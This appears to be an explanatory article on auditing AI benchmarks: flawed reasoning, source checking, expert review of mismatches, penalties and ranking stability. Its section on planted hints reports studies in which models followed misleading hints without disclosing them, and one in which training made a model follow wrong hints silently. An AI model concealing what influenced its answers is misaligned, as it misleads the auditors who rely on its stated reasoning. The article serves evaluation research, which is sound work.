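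Memorised answers are one likely source of flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues use the term "miracle step" for an unjustified jump to a correct result. They made the small model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely replies. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems on which the model had made a miracle step, compared with 63% of those on which it had reached the right answer through reasoning with other flaws. The model could apparently recall many of these answers without working them out.

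They also tested leading 2025 models on 32 problems that the small model had solved only by flawed reasoning. Four of GPT-5's 29 correct answers had flawed reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. These problems were especially likely to provoke such errors, so flawed reasoning should be less common on ordinary problems.

### Checking each claim against its source

Answers that rely on documents need a different kind of audit. The auditor lists the factual claims in the answer, finds the relevant passage for each, and decides whether the passage supports it. The documents can support the final answer well without supporting the details around it.

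Ning and colleagues carried out such an audit for SearchHorizonBench, their benchmark for deciding when an AI agent should search the web. One question is where Leonard Nathan was born. A response might name the right place but add a date of birth that isn't in the source paragraphs.

Two panels of AI reviewers independently examined 812 distinct answers to 153 questions. The reviewers first answered each question from the source paragraphs alone, and saw the reference answer and the agents' answers only after they had recorded their own. The results were:

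| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| The source supported the final answer | 437 (54%) | 451 (56%) |
| The source supported every claim | 188 (23%) | 191 (24%) |

Fewer than half of the answers with a supported conclusion were therefore supported in full. The unsupported claims may still be correct, because the agents could search the web and may have found details that weren't in the paragraphs given to the reviewers. If a model must answer from a particular document, Yu and colleagues recommend counting any claim that the document doesn't support as a failure. If the model can use any source, they recommend that the auditor record the claim as unknown until someone has looked further.

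The audited answers aren't a representative sample either. Ning and colleagues deliberately included answers their graders disagreed on and questions with doubtful reference answers, so full support is probably more common in the benchmark as a whole. The panels agreed on 95.4% of the answers, but both used models from the same family, which could make the same mistakes.

### Testing faithfulness with planted hints

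An auditor can't tell whether an argument is faithful by reading it, because the text may omit something that influenced the model. Researchers therefore add an influence themselves by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

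In an influential early experiment of this kind, Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 300 questions from MMLU and all 198 from GPQA Diamond. The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models didn't consistently acknowledge the hint more often.

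The kind of hint made a large difference:

| Content of the hint | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes that this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this option as the key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone gained unauthorised access to the answer key, which gives this option | 79.4% |

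The models Young tested may look more faithful than the earlier ones partly because the hints were more explicit. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of them, almost twice its earlier rate, although Young notes that the model and the standard for counting an acknowledgement may also have changed. Some answers may also have switched to the hinted option by chance, so there was no influence to acknowledge. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead of a hint would show how often that happens.

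Deciding what counts as an acknowledgement is just as difficult. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A search for key phrases found acknowledgements in 74.4%. Adding a panel of language models to judge the remaining cases raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, found acknowledgements in 69.7%. For the hint about the professor, the rates were 97.3% with the search and panel and 53.9% with Claude. A model can mention the professor's opinion and then present its answer as its own conclusion, which satisfies a search for the word "professor" but not the stricter test. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the search and panel, and seventh by Claude's judgments.

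Later experiments have tested other kinds of influence. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) compared fabricated medical evidence with a bare assertion that a certain answer was correct. The assertion changed answers more often, and the models disclosed it least. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted the influence in the model's own reasoning instead of the question, for example by inserting a thought that the model should avoid naming Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. Such thoughts affected the models' answers, but the models didn't disclose them.

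Training can make a model more likely to follow a hint without mentioning it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints, 75% of which were correct. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned them. Changing the training method to make the answer depend more on the written reasoning reduced this behaviour.

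Most of these experiments use misleading hints, but helpful ones, such as a memorised answer, are more likely to distort a benchmark. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, their written reasoning will rarely show that they had memorised the answer.

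### What an audit of unfaithful reasoning can show

An audit can still establish whether the stated argument is good, even if that argument didn't cause the answer. If a model has memorised the answer to the drug question and then writes out a correct derivation, a pharmacologist can check the derivation and rely on it. Similarly, a mathematician who needs a proof doesn't have to know how the model found it.

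The audit doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem without the memorised answer. To test this, the evaluator could change the enzyme's share of the clearance from 80% to 70% and see whether the model answers 3.3. The cause of an answer also matters to a hospital that wants to predict how a model will treat its next patient. A model that follows whatever diagnosis the referring doctor suggests may write a convincing argument for each one, and an audit of these arguments alone could miss that the model is following the doctor.

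### When the full reasoning is hidden

Many developers show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. Of the 32 models that Braitsch and colleagues tested, 17 gave their full reasoning, six gave summaries and nine gave neither. The reasoning audit covered only the 17 models that gave their full reasoning. Its finding that 91% of the reasoning was high quality therefore doesn't apply to the Gemini models or the main GPT-5 models, which gave only summaries.

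A summary lets an auditor check the claims it contains, but not the steps it leaves out. Yu and colleagues recommend marking as unknown anything the auditor can't see, so that a model doesn't get credit for reasoning nobody has examined.

Evaluators can instead ask every model for a complete written solution and audit that, as Dekoninck and colleagues did. Every model is then audited on the same kind of text, but asking for it can change what the benchmark measures. When Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues asked for a reason for each option, Gemma-3-27B's accuracy fell from 77% to 62%, and the other three models lost four or five percentage points.

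A written solution may also leave out influences that appear in the hidden reasoning. Using a keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and zero.

If a task requires the model to act, evaluators can also audit its actions, which they can log even when its reasoning is hidden. *KlinikeBench* (2026) consists of 333 diagnostic tasks, each with a list of questions that the model must ask and tools that it must use. Claude Opus 5 gave the right diagnosis in 90.7% of the tasks but met every requirement in only 29.4%. It covered about 90% of the required questions, but its completion rate for the required tools was 44.1%, so most of its failures came from the tools. Some of the skipped steps may have been unnecessary for a particular patient, so a specialist would have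 to review them before concluding that the model had made its diagnosis too hastily.

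## How to tell model error from benchmark error

Auditors can estimate how much of a measured gap is the model's own error by having specialists work out the correct answers to a sample of items.

### An audit procedure

1. Set aside the non-answers and count them by type.
2. Draw one random sample from the answers that match the reference and another from those that don't.
3. Give each question to two specialists in its subfield, without any answers, and have each record their own.
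4. Show them the model's answer and the reference answer in random order and in the same plain format, without saying which is which. Ask whether each is right.
5. Then show them the author's rationale and the model's reasoning. They may change their verdicts, but the first ones stay on record.
6. If they still disagree, ask a third specialist to decide.

The specialists then assign each mismatch to one of four causes: model error, wrong reference answer, undetermined item or grader error. If the model and the reference are both wrong, the item counts as a model error.

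The order of the steps matters because people tend to accept an answer once they have seen it, as the physicians who relabelled MedQA may have done. A model's fluent explanation could sway experts in the same way, but it can also reveal a slip in their own derivation, so they read it last. When the model's answer matches the reference, auditors can add a wrong answer from another model so that the experts can't tell there was a match.

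*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, includes an expert check with several of these features. Two specialists each read the same 144 graded answers without seeing the model's name. The automatic grader had marked 83 of the answers correct, 43 incorrect and 18 partly correct. The specialists agreed with each other on 97% of them. When a specialist disagreed with the grader, the grader had usually been too strict (28 readings), but in 12 readings it had been too generous. An audit of only the answers marked incorrect would have missed those 12.

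A stronger model is probably not a good substitute for the third specialist. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-graded 40 proofs on which model graders and a human had disagreed. It saw neither side's grade and sided with the model graders 45% of the time, which does little to show which side was right.

### A worked example

An invented benchmark has 1,000 items. A model answers all of them and matches the reference on 700, so its measured gap to a perfect score is 30 points. Suppose that specialists review every item and find the following:

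| Graded as | Finding | Items | Was the model right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | The shared answer is right | 686 | Yes |
| Match | The shared answer is wrong | 14 | No |
| Mismatch | Model error | 150 | No |
| Mismatch | Wrong reference answer | 75 | Yes |
| Mismatch | Grader error | 30 | Yes |
| Mismatch | Undetermined item | 45 | Can't be settled |

The model was right on 686 + 75 + 30 = 791 items. Its accuracy is 791 / 955, or 82.8%, if the 45 undetermined items are left out. Over all 1,000 items, its accuracy is between 79.1%, if every undetermined answer is wrong, and 83.6%, if every one is right.

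Half of the 30 lost points came from model errors. The model made another 14 errors that earned 1.4 points because the reference contained the same mistakes. The model's errors therefore total 16.4 points, compared with a measured gap of 30.

Auditors who looked only at the mismatches would miss those 14 errors and put the model's accuracy at 84.3%. The difference is small here, but it can be much larger on a benchmark with more wrong reference answers. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures kept because a model had failed to label them correctly. About half come from ImageNet, a standard image collection that other researchers have since relabelled. Of the ImageNet pictures Guo could check against the new labels, 32% had no correct label in the benchmark.

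Guo first added the correct labels as accepted answers and left the wrong ones in place. The best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Guo then stopped accepting the wrong labels. On the pictures that had a valid label, the same model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. It gained credit for 26% of its earlier errors and lost credit for 13% of its earlier successes, but it had many more successes than errors, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

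### Sampling error and experts' mistakes

Having two specialists solve 1,000 hard questions would be expensive. Suppose they instead review 100 matches and 100 mismatches, and find the same proportions as in the table. Each reviewed mismatch represents three items, and each reviewed match represents seven. The estimated number of right answers is 300 × 0.35 + 700 × 0.98, which is again 791. The standard error is about 15 items, so the model's accuracy on determined items is 82.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±3 points. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take about 170 reviews each of matches and mismatches.

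The interval applies only to these 1,000 questions. Treating them as a sample of all similar questions widens it to nearly 4 points. Even if the 100 matches contained no wrong answers, up to about 3% of the 700 could still be wrong.

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) directs more reviews to groups that are large or whose verdicts are hard to predict. In the example, this rule would assign about 119 of the 200 reviews to mismatches and 81 to matches. Few matches are wrong, but each reviewed match represents more items than a reviewed mismatch does.

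Their method also lets auditors stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. The usual formula gives an unreliable interval if auditors check it after every review and choose when to stop. Lin and colleagues tested the method on 33,403 labels from wildlife records in Kenya. The method needed a median of 603 expert reviews to estimate the error rate to within 2 points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method that also allows early stopping.

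These intervals don't include the experts' own mistakes. Auditors can estimate those by mixing in items whose answers are certain. Guo did this with one volunteer, who missed four of the 14 wrong labels among the known items and didn't object to any correct ones. If the specialists in the worked example also missed 29% of the wrong references, the model would be right and the reference wrong on about 106 items, not 75. The extra 31 items would move out of the model-error row and raise the model's accuracy to 86.1%. This change is as large as the sampling error, but an estimate from 14 items is very rough.

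### An audit of physics benchmarks

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) at Yale attributed errors in this way. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 502 text-only questions from four benchmarks. The original graders accepted 252 answers and rejected 250, and physics doctoral students assigned each rejected answer to one cause. The study's "benchmark error" category covers both wrong reference answers and undetermined items.

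| Benchmark | Rejected answers | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE's physics questions | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Some benchmark errors are obvious even without physics training. One HLE question asks for (1 − cos *a*) / (1 − cos *b*), where *a* and *b* are angles between stars, and its reference answer is −√2. Neither 1 − cos *a* nor 1 − cos *b* can be negative, so their ratio can't be either. The model's answer was 2 − √2. A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron was in flight but gives no distance, speed or timing data. The model replied that no option could be selected, and was marked wrong because the reference answer was "33 ns". PHYBench's grader compares the form of two expressions, so it gave no credit for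 a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) when the reference was √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity.

According to these results, fewer than 5% of the rejected answers were model errors. That figure is probably too low. The reviewers saw the reference answer, the model's response and an AI-generated preliminary review before they decided. They also classed an item as a benchmark error whenever the question or reference was faulty, even if the model was wrong too. On HLE and PHYBench, they reviewed only questions the model had failed up to five times in a row, and selecting for repeated failure raises the share of faulty questions.

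Two reviewers examined 196 of the questions and chose different causes for 56 (28.6%), which a third review then resolved. Most of these disagreements were about whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault, but in 22, one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not. Those 22 are 11% of the questions reviewed twice, more than double the share attributed to the model in the final verdicts. Even if all 22 were model errors, the total would be at most 34 of the 250 (14%). The finding that most of the rejections were undeserved therefore seems sound, unless the AI-generated reviews misled both reviewers in the same way.

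The rate for HLE is harder to accept as it stands. The 86 faulty questions are 43% of the 202 text-only physics questions, but Yeadon and colleagues found wrong or impossible reference answers in only 16% of the 99 questions they checked. Some of the difference comes from ambiguous questions, which Ansari and colleagues counted as faulty and Yeadon and colleagues largely avoided by choosing questions with exact answers.

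Ansari and colleagues didn't audit the 252 accepted answers, so they can't say how many of those were wrong. They report that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on HLE's physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after they excluded the faulty questions and replaced the graders. The 78.7% figure covers only 116 questions, and all 86 exclusions came from questions this model had failed in the audit run.

### Wrong reference answers and penalties

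Faulty items distort scores more when wrong answers carry a penalty. A penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*. Suppose a share *e* of the reference answers is wrong, and a model that knows every right answer always answers. It earns a point on each sound item and pays the penalty on each faulty one, so its average score is

(1 − *e*) − *e* × *t*/(1 − *t*)

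| Share of wrong references | Threshold 50% (penalty 1) | Threshold 75% (penalty 3) | Threshold 90% (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 15% | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.50 |

The score reaches zero when *t* equals 1 − *e*. At any higher threshold, a model whose answers are all correct scores below one that always abstains. Giving the model the fault rate wouldn't help, because its best strategy would then be to abstain on every question.

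Penalties can also reverse a ranking. If 15% of the reference answers are wrong and the threshold is 90%, the perfect model scores −0.50. A model that knows only 60% of the answers and abstains on the rest scores −0.30, because it answers fewer of the faulty items.

The same thing happens to the model in the worked example, which has a smaller share of wrong references but also suffers from grader errors and undetermined items. The corrected scores below are averages over the 955 determined items:

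| Penalty | Published score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 3 | −0.20 | 0.31 |
| 9 | −2.00 | −0.72 |

At a penalty of 3, the published score implies that a user would be better off without the model, and the corrected score implies the opposite. A benchmark with a 90% threshold therefore needs a fault rate well below 10% before its scores are informative. Few of the expert benchmarks that auditors have examined closely have a fault rate that low.

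### Whether rankings survive

Benchmark makers can reply that most readers only want to know which model is better, and that faulty items lower every model's score. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt gives the best-known version of this defence in *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He argues that benchmarks have contributed rankings, rather than scores, to science.

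His evidence comes mostly from image classification. Models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on other image sets, although their accuracy differs from set to set. Researchers built a set called ImageNot from noisy web data, matching ImageNet in size but otherwise making it as different as they could. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

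Wrong reference answers often leave the ranking of models unchanged because they lower every model's score by the same proportion. If no model matches a wrong reference, each model's score is its true accuracy multiplied by 1 − *e*, where *e* is the fraction of references that are wrong. With 10% wrong references, models with true accuracies of 90% and 85% score 81% and 76.5%.

*BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark about how much time and memory programs need, tested this by corrupting its own labels. Very few pairs of models swapped places, even with about 15% of the labels wrong. Treating label errors as independent for each model overstated the uncertainty about the gap between two models by a factor of two to three. Hardt's group also proved a related theorem for binary classifiers in *Don't Label Twice* (2024), which shows that the better way to compare two classifiers on a fixed budget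 is to collect one imperfect label for each of many items rather than several labels for each of a few.

Results on corrected benchmarks mostly support the defence. Models ranked in a similar order after the revisions of HLE and FrontierMath. On Guo's sample of ImageNet-Hard, the rankings before and after correction had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order. Ansari and colleagues tested three leading models on six physics benchmarks, and the order stayed the same on four.

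Correcting PHYBench changed the ranking of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol was last before the corrections, with 26.5%, 20 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. Afterwards it was first with 90.2%, practically tied with Gemini at 89.9%. Excluding 13 faulty questions could account for only about 4 points of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain, so nearly all of it came from better grading. Grading errors can change a ranking because a grader that rejects unusual notation penalises only the models that use it, whereas every model is marked against the same wrong reference answer.

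*Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) isolates this effect on benchmarks with images. On some multiple-choice tests, the grader needs a rule for responses in which it can't find an answer letter. Changing only that rule and rescoring the same responses moved accuracy by up to 22 points. Accuracy didn't change for the three models that always gave a clear letter.

Wrong references can also reverse the ranking of two models if one shares the authors' mistakes more often than the other. Suppose 10% of the references are wrong. Model X is right on 90% of the items with correct references and matches 10% of the wrong references, while model Y is right on 88% and matches 30%. X scores 82.0% and Y scores 82.2%. Y might match more of the wrong references because its training data included the textbook where the authors picked up their mistakes, or the benchmark's own answers.

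Hardt himself considers the defence weaker for language models. Nobody outside the developer knows how well a model's training data prepared it for a particular test, so a worse model may score higher because it was better prepared. Rankings that combine many tasks are less stable, and adding a weak model to the comparison can change the order at the top. Models used as graders also favour their own answers. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he now thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken, though not beyond repair.

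Model rankings are least reliable at the top, where readers care about them most. *AI Cartography* (2026) adjusted a large collection of leaderboard results for noise. The overall ranking changed moderately, with a correlation of 0.86, but only one model in the top 1% stayed there. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that removing label errors left some rankings on the full ImageNet set unchanged, but correcting the mislabelled images drastically changed how models ranked on those images. Mislabelled items are a small part of ImageNet but may be a large part of an expert benchmark that has been filtered for difficulty.

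A ranking is therefore fairly reliable when the gaps between scores are wide, wrong answers carry no penalty, and the grader doesn't favor any model's style. But a hospital or a safety evaluator needs to know how often a model is right, which a ranking doesn't show. The top-ranked model may still make too many errors for a hospital to use it, or have more dangerous knowledge than a safety evaluator would accept.

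### Comparing a model with human experts

The gap between a model and human experts depends partly on how many experts answer each question. If only one does, each mistake lowers the human score. Suppose experts are right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A panel of three, which needs at least two members to be right, would score 94%. A model with 90% accuracy would score above a single expert but below the panel. Either comparison can be useful, since patients sometimes see one doctor and sometimes a team, but "expert level" means something different in each.

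If only one expert answers each question, nobody can tell whether an answer was marked wrong because the expert slipped, the question belongs to a neighbouring subfield, or the reference answer is faulty. On GPQA, experts later recognised about a quarter of their answers marked wrong as their own mistakes.

Questions the expert can't decide add more uncertainty. Guo's volunteer also examined 200 pictures from another hard set, ImageNet-A, and judged 14 of the labels wrong, which is 10% of the 140 pictures the volunteer could decide. The other 60 were unclear, so the share of wrong labels among all 200 could be from 7% to 37%, even if every decision was correct.

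Faulty reference answers don't always affect people and models equally. If 10% of the references are wrong and experts make the same textbook mistake as the reference writer half the time, the experts score 5 points on those questions, while a model that answers them correctly scores none. The model appears to be 5 points behind, although both do equally well on the questions with sound references.

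A difficulty filter creates a much larger bias. Suppose a group of experts and a model each answer 80% of the submitted questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the benchmark keeps only the questions this model missed, the model scores 0% and the experts still score 80%. The whole gap comes from the choice of questions. The bias is smaller for later models, but it remains because they tend to miss the same questions.

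A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions and similar access to reference works and tools, then put both sets of answers through the same grader and blind audit. It also needs at least two experts per question, because measuring how good the experts are requires knowing how often they make mistakes. The advice to collect one label each for more items is meant for finding the better of two models.

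The number of questions also matters. If one expert answers each of 100 questions and the average score is 85%, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points. The margin is wider if a few people answered most of the questions, because the result then depends on who they were.

### What a benchmark report should disclose

Readers can work out how much of a gap is the model's own error only if the benchmark's makers and the people who test models on it publish enough detail:

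- **Reference answers:** who wrote them, how many a second specialist solved without seeing the answer, and which version of the benchmark the score refers to. After a correction, the report should give scores under both versions.
- **Difficulty filter:** which models it used and what share of the submissions survived. Guo also suggests running the same filter on a set with known labels and publishing the error rate among the items that pass.
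- **Audit:** how many matches and mismatches the reviewers examined, what they saw before deciding, how often they disagreed, and how many items they assigned to each cause.
- **Undetermined items:** their number, with the score if all of them count as right and if all count as wrong.
- **Grader:** the program or the model and its instructions, any numerical tolerance, the treatment of unreadable answers, and the rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers for each model.
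- **Non-answers:** separate counts of abstentions, policy refusals and technical failures, alongside right and wrong answers. The report should also say whether the model knew about any penalty and whether another model supplied fallback answers. Ravikumar would add a measure of calibration.
- **Test conditions:** the tools, reasoning setting and number of attempts.
- **Human baseline:** how many experts answered each question, their fields, the time and tools they had, and whether they answered the same questions as the models.
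- **Uncertainty:** confidence intervals for the differences between models as well as for their scores, including the error from auditing only a sample.
- **Individual responses:** each model's answers and grades, so that others can rescore them when a reference answer changes. If publishing the questions would let developers train on them, the makers can give outside auditors private access.
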